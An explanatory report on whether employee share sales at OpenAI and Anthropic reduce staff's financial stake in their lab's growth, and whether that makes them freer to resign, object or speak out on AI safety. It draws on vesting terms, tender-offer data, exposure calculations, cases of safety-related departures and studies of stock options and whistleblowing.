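# Does letting AI employees sell shares before an IPO loosen their financial ties to their lab's growth?

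## What ties AI employees to their company's growth, and what does a share sale change?

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, did so for years as private companies. Their shares did not trade on any exchange, so employees could not easily sell them. Both companies therefore arranged for staff to sell some of their shares before an initial public offering (IPO), when a company lists its shares for the public to buy. In such an arrangement, usually called a tender offer, staff may sell shares at a set price to chosen investors or to the company.

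Some AI employees who hold shares in their company test models for dangerous abilities or advise on whether a model is safe to release. Others could warn the public or back a law their employer opposes. If their wealth rises with the company's growth, they have a financial reason not to slow it. A tender offer, which lets them sell shares, could leave them freer to act or tie them more closely to that growth. Which effect it has matters for safety culture, the habits and expectations that determine whether staff raise concerns about risks and whether the company acts on them.

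OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that it would not rush to list (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). The company has since moved the expected date into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anthropic listed in November 2026, so its private share sales have ended. Its insiders now face a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell some or all of their shares. The lock-up still covered billions of shares in the week of the listing, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

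### Pay in shares

A company that is short of cash can pay part of a salary in shares. Replacing OpenAI's share-based pay with cash would take about 46% of its annual revenue, based on figures in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Shares also give employees a reason to stay, which Fore takes to be OpenAI's main purpose in granting them, since Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google are trying to hire the same researchers.

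OpenAI's stock compensation in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across roughly 4,000 people. That is 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year each went public, according to NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*. The typical OpenAI employee probably received less, because a few very large grants to senior researchers would pull the average up.

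Employees earn the shares a company grants them in instalments, commonly over four years, through a process called vesting. People who leave normally keep their vested shares and lose the unvested ones. Many companies also have a vesting cliff, which is a waiting period before new staff receive their first instalment. Twelve months is the industry norm. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that OpenAI halved its cliff in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would drop it altogether. The reported aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. OpenAI presumably had bold research in mind rather than dissent, but its reasoning implies that unvested shares can make employees cautious.

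Even after their shares vest, employees at a private company may wait years for liquidity, the ability to turn those shares into cash. Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity* that they may even owe tax on their share pay before they can sell any of it to cover the bill. Tender offers ease this problem by letting employees sell shares while the company is still private. By June 2026, OpenAI had held at least eight such sales in five years, and its employees had received more than $9 billion from them, according to figures from The Information that Wilson cites.

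### How a tender offer runs

Carta's *A founder’s guide to the tender offer* describes the steps in a tender offer. The company first confirms the number of shares and the price, and gets preliminary approval from its board. Lawyers and buyers prepare the documents. Staff then have a set period to decide whether to sell and how much. When it ends, the company settles how many shares each person may sell, and the sellers receive their money.

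McKinnon explains in *Ask a MoFo* that US law requires the window to last at least 20 business days and the buyer to pay promptly after it closes. In practice, the company must also show potential sellers its financial statements, its main risks and anything else material to their decision. In April 2026, the US markets regulator cut the minimum to ten business days for some offers in which a company buys its own shares for cash at a fixed price, according to Carlton Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*.

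The law gives a private company considerable freedom to decide who may sell. A tender offer for a listed company's shares must be open to every holder of that class of share and pay every seller the highest price that any seller gets, but neither rule binds a private company. Many private companies require sellers to have worked there for a set period, often two years, according to *Tender Offers*, a guide from Gunderson Dettmer, a law firm that has worked on more than 250 of these deals. When OpenAI's staff sold shares to the Japanese group SoftBank in 2024, sellers had to have received their share awards more than two years earlier, and current staff took priority over former staff if too many people wanted to sell, according to Goldman (2024), *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*.

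The price in an employee share sale usually follows the valuation that investors agreed to in the company's latest funding round. Ordinary employee shares often sell at 5% to 20% below what those investors paid, because the investors' shares carry better rights. OpenAI's 2024 price of $210 a share matched the $157 billion valuation from its funding round two months before. Anthropic planned its early 2026 sale at the $350 billion valuation it was then discussing with investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The price can also exceed the funding round's valuation. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that in August 2025 OpenAI's staff were preparing to sell at a valuation of $500 billion while a round at $300 billion was still open.

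Most offers cap how much one person may sell, either in dollars or as a percentage of their holdings. OpenAI's cap in 2024 was $10 million. A common cap for current employees is 20% of vested shares. Gunderson Dettmer says the cap is meant to leave staff with enough stock to have a reason to stay and to make the company more valuable. Some companies count unvested shares when calculating the cap, but employees can almost never sell unvested shares.

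The buyer is usually one or more outside investors. In a buyback, the company buys the shares with its own money, as OpenAI did in August 2026, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The seller gives up the same shares either way, but tax authorities are more likely to treat buyback proceeds as pay, which would leave the seller with less after tax.

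### Four ties and four acts

An engineer whose $4 million grant vests evenly over four years has $2 million in vested shares and $2 million in unvested shares after two years. If her company holds a tender offer capped at 20% of vested shares and she sells all she can, she receives $400,000 before tax.

An employee's vested shares tie her to the company because their value depends on how well it does, whether or not she still works there. Her unvested shares tie her because she must stay to earn them. She can also expect future grants, since companies often award more shares to people they want to keep, but these aren't promised and her managers will decide their size. The last tie is access to later sales. While the company stays private, its tender offers are her main way to sell vested shares, and the company decides who may take part.

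The sale directly reduces only the employee's vested shares, from $2 million to $1.6 million. She still has $2 million in unvested shares and the same prospect of new grants, and she still depends on the company for her next chance to sell. Having $400,000 in cash may well change how much she would mind losing any of that, but this effect, unlike the reduction in her shares, varies from person to person.

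An AI employee who comes to think her company is taking unacceptable risks could resign, object inside the company, criticise it in public, or support rules that would slow it down. Her ties to the company affect these choices in different ways.

An employee who resigns immediately loses her unvested shares and future grants. She keeps her vested shares, but they could become harder to sell if the company favours current staff in later sales.

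An employee doesn't forfeit anything simply by objecting inside the company. But her managers might give her a smaller grant next year or, at worst, dismiss her, in which case she would also lose her unvested shares. Future grants are probably the tie that matters most here, because a manager can reduce them without giving a reason.

Public criticism carries the same dangers for a current employee, but they are greater. A former employee has no unvested shares or future grants to lose. She can still lose access to later sales, and any vested shares she holds would fall in value if the criticism did real damage. The company could pressure her only through her access to later sales.

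An employee who supports regulation can lose money through the share price, even if nobody at the company knows she has donated to a campaign or written to a legislator. If the law passes and growth slows, her vested and unvested shares both lose value, and she gets less from later share sales. How much she could lose depends on her exposure, the money she would lose if the company's shares became worthless. But one person's support rarely decides whether a law passes, so she can expect to lose little by speaking up for it. If exposure discourages her, it may do so mostly by making her less inclined to think such laws are wise.

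| Tie | If the employee leaves | Does a sale reduce it directly? | Acts it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | Normally kept | Yes, by the amount sold | Supporting regulation; public criticism |
| Unvested shares | Lost | No | Resigning; objecting inside and public criticism, where dismissal is a risk; supporting regulation |
| Expected future grants | Lost | No | Resigning; objecting inside; public criticism by current staff |
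| Access to later sales | Depends on the company's terms | No | Resigning; public criticism, including by former staff; supporting regulation, through the sale price |

A tender offer therefore directly affects a tie that matters for regulation, but barely affects the ties that make resigning expensive. If it makes employees more willing to resign, that must be because of the cash they get for their shares.

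### Two views of a sale

On one view, selling shares makes employees more independent of their company. Before a sale, nearly all of an employee's wealth may be in company shares that she cannot sell and may owe tax on. Afterwards, part of it is in cash that her managers do not control. Someone with several years' living costs saved can afford to give up unvested shares, take a job at a charity or a regulator, or hire a lawyer before speaking to a journalist. The first million dollars adds far more to most people's security than the fifth, so even a capped sale could provide most of the independence that money can give. She also has less of her own money at stake in whether any particular bill is defeated. Without tender offers, she would hold the same shares but be unable to sell them, and would need the company to keep growing until it listed before she received any money.

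The opposing view is that tender offers reward staff for rapid growth and give them a reason to wait for more. The price tends to follow the latest funding round, so a higher valuation soon means a larger payment, without the wait for an IPO. The cap leaves most of each person's shares unsold, and the lawyers who design these offers say it is meant to keep staff invested in the company's success. Companies hold the sales to keep people. Clark calls them an important tool for retaining talent, and in Wilson's account they eased the pressure that builds up when staff cannot sell. A company would have little reason to hold a sale every year if it expected the sale to loosen its researchers' financial ties. Carlton Fields observes that recurring offers are becoming a regular part of pay at private companies, so staff can usually wait for another one, and the company will choose who takes part.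 On this view, the engineer's $400,000 makes the rest of her shares feel more like money and gives her more reason to want the next valuation to be higher.

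## How much of an employee's exposure does selling remove?

An early employee of OpenAI or Anthropic may hold far more than the engineer with the $4 million grant. Suppose a researcher has $0.5 million in savings, $20 million in vested shares and $10 million in unvested shares. Her exposure is $30 million, counting both kinds of shares. Her company then holds a tender offer that lets staff sell up to 20% of their vested shares. She sells the full 20% for $4 million, pays 35% of that in tax and keeps $2.6 million, which brings her savings to $3.1 million.

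### The dollars still at stake

Her exposure falls by 13%, from $30 million to $26 million. This is less than the offer's 20% cap because the cap applies only to vested shares, and a third of hers are unvested.

Whatever the share price does, she has 13% less at stake than if she had sold nothing. If the price doubles, her remaining shares are worth $52 million, whereas she would have had $60 million without selling. Growth can still restore her exposure to its earlier level, since a 15% rise in the price makes her remaining shares worth $30 million again.

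People who think a sale loosens the tie are in effect comparing the seller with a colleague who kept everything, while people who disagree are comparing her with herself a year earlier. Only the first comparison isolates the sale's effect. But if the worry is how much a lab's staff stand to lose by slowing it down, her total holding matters more, and a capped sale can't offset a doubling of the lab's valuation. New grants also add to her total. At OpenAI's 2025 average of about $1.5 million in stock per employee, it would take less than three years of grants to replace the $4 million she sold, even if the share price stayed flat.

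Recent price rises have been much larger than 15%. OpenAI's staff sold shares at a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, and six months later the company raised $122 billion at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If the $852 billion includes the new money, as headline valuations usually do, investors valued the existing company at $730 billion, 46% more than in October. An employee who had sold less than about 31% of her whole holding, including unvested shares, would then have had more at stake after six months than before the sale.

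Anthropic's share price rose even faster. Bloomberg Law noted that the $350 billion valuation planned for its staff sale in early 2026 was "pre-money", meaning that it excluded the cash investors were about to put in. Anthropic (2026) lists a further round in May, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. If the earlier round brought in $20 billion to $30 billion, the share price multiplied by roughly 2.4 in under four months. The researcher's $26 million would have become about $62 million. To have no more at stake in May than in February, she would have had to sell $17.5 million of her $20 million in vested shares, more than four times what a 20% cap allows.

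### How much the loss would hurt

If we measure her exposure in dollars, a loss of a given size counts the same whether the collapse leaves her with $0.5 million or $3.1 million. Most people would care a great deal about that difference.

Economists often capture it with logarithmic utility, which takes the natural logarithm of a person's wealth as the measure of how well off she is. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount, 0.69, so going from $1 million to $2 million is as great an improvement as going from $10 million to $20 million. If *c* is the researcher's cash and *E* her exposure, a collapse of the shares costs her

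ln((*c* + *E*) / *c*) = ln(1 + *E*/*c*)

and the size of the loss depends only on the ratio of exposure to cash.

Before the sale, a collapse would reduce the logarithm of her wealth by ln(30.5/0.5) = 4.11, equivalent to her wealth halving almost six times. After the sale, the reduction would be ln(29.1/3.1) = 2.24, or a little over three halvings. If the price then doubles, this rises to ln(55.1/3.1) = 2.88. She would then have $52 million at stake, up from $30 million before the sale, but losing it would be easier to bear. The price would have to rise about sevenfold after the sale for a collapse to hurt as much as it would have before she sold.

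How much exposure she removes depends heavily on how much she may sell. OpenAI capped sales at $10 million a person in 2024 and $30 million in 2025. Either cap would let her sell much more than 20% of her vested shares, assuming she had held them long enough to qualify.

| Shares sold | Cash afterwards | Exposure | Loss in a collapse (log scale) | Exposure if the price doubles | Loss in a collapse after doubling |
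|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5m | $30m | 4.11 | $60m | 4.80 |
| $4m (20% of vested) | $3.1m | $26m | 2.24 | $52m | 2.88 |
| $10m | $7.0m | $20m | 1.35 | $40m | 1.90 |
| $20m (all vested) | $13.5m | $10m | 0.55 | $20m | 0.91 |

If the employee sells all her vested shares, her exposure stays below its starting level even after the share price doubles. With the 20% cap, only the log measure improves.

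These figures assume that the shares become worthless, that she values them at the sale price and counts her unvested shares as already hers, and that she has no other income. They also count shares before tax but cash after tax. Deducting 35% from the shares as well changes the figures from 4.11, 2.24 and 2.88 to 3.69, 1.86 and 2.48, so they still fall and then partly rise again.

Her starting savings matter much more. If she begins with $3 million instead of $0.5 million, the three figures become 2.40 before the sale, 1.73 after it and 2.33 after the doubling, so the doubling reverses nearly all of the sale's improvement. If she begins with more than about $3.5 million, a collapse after the doubling would hurt more than a collapse before the sale. (The threshold is the *s* that solves 30/*s* = 52/(*s* + 2.6).) An employee with little money outside the company would therefore lose more dollars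 in a collapse after the doubling than in one before the sale, but would find the loss easier to bear. This effect weakens with each later sale, because she has more savings each time.

It may not hold even for a first-time seller if she counts her future earnings as wealth. An experienced AI researcher can expect other employers to want her. If she values that prospect at $5 million, the sequence is 1.86 at the start, 1.44 after the sale and 2.00 after the doubling, so she ends up slightly worse placed than when she began. For many staff at these labs, this is arguably more realistic than assuming they have only their savings. But whatever ruined one lab's shares might also depress hiring across the industry, which would shrink her $5 million just when she needed it.

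A total collapse is also an extreme case. A law that slowed the company down might cut the share price by a fifth. Her loss on the log scale would then be 0.22 before the sale, 0.20 after it and 0.21 once the price had doubled. The sale makes almost no difference to this loss because nearly all her wealth is still in the shares. It protects her against ruin but leaves her stake in ordinary price changes, including any that regulation might cause, about the same. Selling all $20 million of vested shares would cut the loss to 0.09, so a large enough sale does reduce that stake.

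Resigning would cost her $10 million in unvested shares whether she left before or after the sale. After deducting tax on everything she holds, her wealth is $20 million both before and after the sale, and giving up the unvested shares would reduce the log of that wealth by 0.39 in both cases. The sale does change what she would leave with. Before it, she would have $0.5 million in cash and $20 million in shares that she might be unable to sell for years, compared with $3.1 million in cash and $16 million in shares afterwards.

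### What the shares are worth to her

The same reasoning predicts how much an employee should want to sell. The certainty equivalent of a risky holding is the amount of safe money its owner would accept in exchange for it. For someone with most of her wealth in one company, that amount can be far below the market price.

Suppose the researcher thinks her shares are equally likely to double or become worthless, so their expected value equals their $30 million market value. Before the sale, her shares and savings together are worth as much to her as a safe √(60.5 × 0.5) = $5.5 million, only $5 million more than her savings alone. After she sells $4 million of shares and pays $1.4 million of that in tax, what she holds is worth as much to her as a safe √(55.1 × 3.1) = $13.1 million, more than double the earlier figure.

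Those odds are harsh, but milder ones lead to a similar conclusion. If the shares are equally likely to double or halve, their expected gain is 25%. A person with logarithmic utility who could choose freely would still put only half of her wealth into them, while the researcher has 98% of hers there. If staff at these labs thought about money this way and had few other assets, most would sell everything they were allowed to.

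### What staff sold

OpenAI's sale to SoftBank in late 2024 came closest to a full sale. About 400 current and former employees qualified. OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff, so at least four in five of them could not sell any shares. Those who qualified held $2 billion of eligible stock, and SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion, Goldman reported. If too many people wanted to sell, former staff were guaranteed sales of at least $2 million each. The completed sale came to about $1.5 billion, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. That was nearly as much as SoftBank had offered to buy.

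The October 2025 sale was more than four times as large. *OpenAI hits US$500 billion valuation after share sale to SoftBank, others* (Hu and Shah, 2025) reports that current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI had been ready to let them sell $10.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025). They left more than a third of that amount unsold.

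More than 600 people took part, and about 75 of them sold the full $30 million, according to *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by The Currency. Those 75 sold about $2.25 billion in total, and the others averaged around $8 million each, enough to give almost anyone years of security. For many, this was the first chance to sell, according to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, so it probably added more to their security than later sales would.

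OpenAI raised the cap from $10 million to $30 million that autumn after investors asked for a higher one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Under the old cap, the same sellers could have sold at most $5.1 billion in shares. OpenAI's staff roughly doubled between the end of 2024 and 2025, so the two-year holding rule must have prevented about half of them from selling anything.

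In Anthropic's early 2026 sale, staff also sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors were willing to buy, according to the technology news outlet The Information, as cited by 金融界.

In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at the $852 billion valuation, according to 赵's *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*. This was the largest of the four sales in dollars, but it amounted to 0.8% of OpenAI's value, compared with 1.3% for the previous sale in October 2025.

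| Sale | Valuation | Buyer | Amount on offer | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157bn | SoftBank | Up to $1.6bn | About $1.5bn |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500bn | Five investment groups | Up to $10.3bn | $6.6bn |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350bn or more, before new money | Outside investors | $5bn to $6bn of demand | Less than the demand |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852bn | OpenAI | | About $7bn |

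### Why some kept their shares

The October 2025 shortfall is the best documented, but it is ambiguous. In August of that year, staff were planning to sell about $6 billion, according to Clark, and they ended up selling slightly more, $6.6 billion. Sales fell short because OpenAI later authorised a much larger total, which may have been more than eligible people could actually have sold. Seven in eight sellers stopped short of the $30 million cap. Some of them must have run out of eligible shares, and we can't tell from the totals how many had more to sell and chose not to.

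Still, $3.7 billion is a lot of unsold stock, and people close to the deal favored optimism as the explanation. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) cites a person familiar with the sale who said the shortfall could mean staff were confident in the business over the long term. SiliconANGLE reported that staff also saw it as a sign of confidence. But the company and its shareholding employees both gain if outsiders believe this, so their word alone should not count for much.

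With logarithmic utility and 98% of her wealth in the shares, the researcher would decline to sell only if she thought the price about twice as likely to double as to halve. If the shares could only double or become worthless, she would have to be about 99% sure they would double. The first kind of optimism was surely common at OpenAI in October 2025, when the company's valuation had more than tripled in a year. It is harder to believe that hundreds of people were 99% sure. Those who kept most of their wealth in shares had probably stopped treating a collapse as a real possibility, or minded risk less than logarithmic utility implies.

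A low price is a weak explanation for why OpenAI employees kept shares they could have sold in October 2025, because buyers were paying well above the valuation in the company's latest funding round. It fits Anthropic better, since its valuation was rising very fast and staff could sell only at about the price that investors in the new round were paying. But an employee who thinks $350 billion is too low because Anthropic will soon be worth more is an optimist about the company, and we can't tell from the sales figures whether employees kept shares because of the price or because of optimism.

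Tax gives people a reason to delay selling only if waiting lowers the bill. US tax rates are lower on gains from shares held for more than a year, but because of OpenAI's two-year rule, many of its sellers had already held theirs that long. Tax also removes little of the security that a sale provides. If the researcher paid 50% tax on her $4 million instead of 35%, the loss from a collapse would be 2.43 after the sale, still far below 4.11. Staff sold about $7 billion of shares in August 2026 even though selling in a buyback risked a higher tax bill, which is further evidence against tax being the main reason to delay.

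Tax matters more to people who plan to give shares away. Some of those who reached the $30 million cap put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts where gifts are irrevocable but the donor can advise on later grants. According to Tech Brew, a donor can deduct the gift from her taxable income and avoid capital gains tax on the shares. A gift lowers her exposure without giving her any cash. If the researcher gave away $4 million of shares instead of selling them, her exposure would still fall to $26 million, but a collapse would reduce the logarithm of her wealth by 3.97, because she would have only her original $0.5 million left. The OpenAI donors already had their $30 million, less tax, so their gifts removed exposure from shares that the cap would not let them sell.

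Some Anthropic staff may also have waited because they thought they would do better by selling after the company listed, a possibility The Information raised in the report 金融界 cites. A listing would eventually free them from the company's sale caps, and they might get a higher price. Shares worth $4 million at the February price had risen on paper to about $9.6 million by May 2026. The company listed in November, though its lock-up still limits who can sell.

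An expected listing explains less at OpenAI. The company confidentially filed to go public in June 2026, according to 赵, eight months after staff sold shares in October 2025. If staff had been holding out for a listing, they should have been most reluctant to sell in August 2026, after the filing. They did sell a smaller share of the company then than in October, but OpenAI was buying the shares with its own cash and may have limited the amount itself, so the drop is weak evidence of what staff wanted.

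Employees who wait for a listing also risk the price falling before they can sell. During the dot-com boom, many employees had to wait to sell even after their companies went public, and lost much of their paper wealth when the market crashed, according to Tech Brew. Holding shares paid off at OpenAI and Anthropic over a short and very favourable period, but those gains do not show that holding was prudent.

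Some staff may have kept shares because they already had enough money. The researcher's first $4 million of sales cuts her loss in a collapse from 4.11 to 2.24, but increasing sales from $10 million to $20 million cuts it only from 1.35 to 0.55. Someone who had already sold $8 million could be secure for life and feel free to risk the rest. She would have most of the independence that cash can offer, while choosing to keep a large stake in the company's growth.

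## Does cash in hand make staff freer to resign or speak out?

Among the OpenAI staff who sold shares in October 2025, those who sold less than the $30 million cap made about $8 million each on average. After 35% tax, that leaves $5.2 million, enough to cover household spending of $150,000 a year for more than 30 years. If any of them had stayed at the company or kept quiet because they needed money, the sale should have freed them to resign or speak out.

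### How savings could free someone

Someone who resigns loses her salary at once. The researcher from the earlier example, who kept $2.6 million from her sale, could go without a salary for 17 years at the same rate of spending. The engineer with the $4 million grant would keep $260,000 of her $400,000, which would last about 21 months. Either could afford a long job search and wouldn't have to accept the first offer, which might well come from another AI lab.

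Savings also pay for lawyers. An employee who wants to talk to a journalist needs to know what her confidentiality agreement allows, and she may need a lawyer to defend her if the company disagrees. If a dispute cost $200,000, it would take 8% of the researcher's proceeds but three quarters of the engineer's. The engineer's proceeds would therefore cover legal advice and an unhurried job search, but probably not a court case as well.

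Money from a share sale should also make it easier for employees to object without leaving. A manager can threaten an employee's job or her next grant, but she has less to fear if she could live for years without either. Cash may even work better than a promise of protection, because it doesn't depend on her employer keeping its word. According to the American Accounting Association, as many as half of employees who witness misconduct don't disclose it. The association also describes an experiment in which explicit assurances against retaliation had the opposite of their intended effect.

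This assumes that the employee already thinks something is wrong and that a lack of money stops her from acting. The second assumption is doubtful for the researcher. She had $0.5 million before the sale, enough for more than three years' spending, so fear of hardship should not have held her back much. If she resigned after the sale, she would still lose $10 million in unvested shares. A sale helps employees who are afraid of running out of money more than those who are reluctant to give up a fortune.

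Staff with small savings, large mortgages or relatives to support would gain the most freedom from selling shares. But many of them are recent hires, whom OpenAI's two-year rule kept out of its share sales.

Other obstacles have little to do with money. People who report wrongdoing risk their colleagues' disapproval, may struggle to find work in the same industry, and may feel disloyal. A foreign employee on a US H-1B work visa generally has only 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor or change her status, however much money she has.

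At AI labs, the belief that rivals would act less responsibly may matter more than any of these factors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company's staff understood the risks but thought they had to win the race because no competitor would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Someone who believes this will think that resigning makes the world less safe, and having cash gives her no reason to think otherwise.

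### A resignation two months before vesting

Coxon had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his departure on X on 7 September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff there had to stay for six before any shares vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He therefore left with no Anthropic shares.

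He would have earned the first instalment of his grant if he had waited two more months. If the grant vested evenly over four years, that instalment would have been an eighth of the total. The size of his grant is not public, but an eighth of a grant the size of the engineer's would be $500,000. He would have given up the other seven eighths whether he resigned in September or November, so resigning before the first instalment accounted for only a small part of what he lost.

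He still held shares in OpenAI when he resigned, so he had not sold everything, but it is not publicly known whether he had ever sold any. He may have had two chances to sell. His dates suggest that he joined OpenAI around the autumn of 2023, so his earliest shares could just have met the two-year rule by the October 2025 sale. The second chance would have been the company's August 2026 buyback, which was also open to former staff and took place only weeks before he resigned.

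Coxon's departure does not show whether financial security makes staff freer to resign. Supporters of share sales could argue that it did in his case, because nearly three years at OpenAI would have left most researchers with substantial savings, and perhaps cash from a sale, so he could afford to give up a second grant. But he may have been alarmed enough to leave even with no savings, or confident that he could find other work. These explanations fit the facts equally well, and even proof that he had sold OpenAI shares would not settle which is right.

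Coxon wants governments to limit AI training to 5% of computing power, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). A limit that strict would presumably reduce the value of OpenAI, and so of his remaining shares. He was therefore willing to campaign against his financial interest, although we don't know how much those shares were worth compared with his savings.

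Leaving before vesting also made him more credible. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. A colleague who had first sold $10 million of shares would find it easier to resign, but she would be less credible because critics could say she had waited until the company made her rich.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was right that staff believed AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Both presumably had unvested shares and future grants at stake. They may have felt safe because they had money, because they were hard to replace, or because Anthropic tolerates such statements. If Anthropic's tolerance was the reason, its safety culture gave them the freedom to speak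 that a share sale is supposed to provide.

### People who left after years of vesting

Axios contrasts Coxon with earlier researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, "presumably after their stock vested." Three well-known researchers fit that description, but their cases differ a lot.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 after ten years and said he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. He very likely had cash in hand. Google's parent company is publicly traded, so he could have sold vested shares on most trading days without waiting for a tender offer, and he had also sold a start-up to Google in 2013. But he was 75 and said his age was part of the reason he left.

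Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 and co-led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By then, most of a four-year grant made when he joined would have vested. He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he replaced his OpenAI shares with Anthropic shares.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left the same week. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) places him at the start of a wave of safety-minded departures. Yet his farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AI, and he founded a competing lab a month later. His wealth may have made it easier to leave and start the lab, but he did not criticise OpenAI in public.

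Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months, to start a company selling training data to AI labs. His reasons were unrelated to safety. He left even though he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after an IPO and a lock-up, according to *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026). He advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could, because he thought the labs were overvalued.

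Ho's departure shows that people can leave without selling first, at least when they have a promising business to go to. Leike, Sutskever and Ho all stayed in AI. Researchers with enough money to leave an employer may use it to start a competitor just as easily as to support themselves while they speak out.

We could not learn from more examples of this kind whether selling shares causes people to leave, because we hear about those who resign in protest and almost never about those who had the same worries and stayed. Suppose 400 employees at a lab are seriously worried, and 300 of them have sold shares. Twelve resign in protest, nine of whom had sold. Three quarters of those who resigned were sellers, but selling made no difference, since 3% of both sellers and non-sellers resigned.

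Even if employees who sold shares resigned or spoke out more often than those who didn't, the sale might not be the reason, because someone who already plans to leave has good reason to sell all they can first. People who give up millions of dollars on principle are also probably unusual. Money may matter less to them than to their colleagues, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a sale affects everyone else.

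OpenAI's two-year rule could support a much better test. It would compare employees whose shares reached the two-year mark just before the October 2025 sale, and who could therefore sell, with those whose shares reached it just afterwards. The two groups should otherwise be similar. If more of those who could sell resigned or raised formal objections over the following year, that would be good evidence that the cash mattered. Only OpenAI has the records, and it has not published such a comparison.

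### Who signed the "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It claimed that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that their own corporate governance would not be enough to overcome these incentives. Platformer reports that the signatories blamed confidentiality agreements for their inability to voice their concerns. The letter's claim about financial incentives concerned the companies, and it did not argue that employees kept quiet because they owned shares.

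Seven people signed by name. Five were former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dispute with the company over its exit agreement had already become public. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

Every current OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. Current staff had jobs, unvested shares and future grants to lose. Vested shares are a less likely explanation for the difference, since former staff normally hold them too. The numbers are tiny, and people who leave may have been bolder to begin with. Still, the pattern suggests that cash would help current staff speak out mainly by making it easier to get by if they were fired.

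Speaking out in a large group can also protect employees. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. Many must have held large amounts of stock. But asking for the means to slow a whole industry is milder than accusing one's own employer, and a company can hardly dismiss hundreds of researchers at once.

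### Stock options and whistleblowing

The largest body of evidence on pay and speaking out comes from studies of accounting fraud. It mostly concerns stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price and profit if the market price rises above it.

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) compares the options granted to ordinary staff at 663 US companies that shareholders had sued over misleading accounts between 1996 and 2011 with grants at similar companies. While the misreporting lasted, the accused companies granted options worth an average of 2.49% of their outstanding shares, against 1.62% at the others. Fortune (2017) reports a smaller difference of 14%, perhaps because that figure adjusts for other differences between the companies, and adds that grants fell by 32% once the fraud stopped.

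Among companies that misreported, those that avoided a whistleblower had granted options worth 2.44% of their shares, 78% more than the 1.37% granted by those that employees exposed. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a reason to keep quiet.

The researchers did not observe what any employee knew or why she said nothing. Posner (2016), in a summary for the law firm Cooley, describes deliberate discouragement as the researchers' theory. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, calls the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects, and says that other explanations remain open. For example, fast-growing companies may both grant more options and face more pressure to inflate their results. Staff who expect the share price to rise may also value options more highly and be slower to suspect fraud.

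The study applies only partly to AI labs. Exposing false accounts directly threatens the share price, because the fraud was inflating it. A safety warning may barely move the price. Axios reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views two days after he resigned, and Anthropic still went public two months later. An AI employee who raises a safety concern may therefore put less of her shares' value at risk than an employee who exposes fraud. The study also measures grants rather than sales. It suggests that owning a stake can keep people quiet, but it doesn't show that selling a fifth of that stake would make them more likely to speak out.

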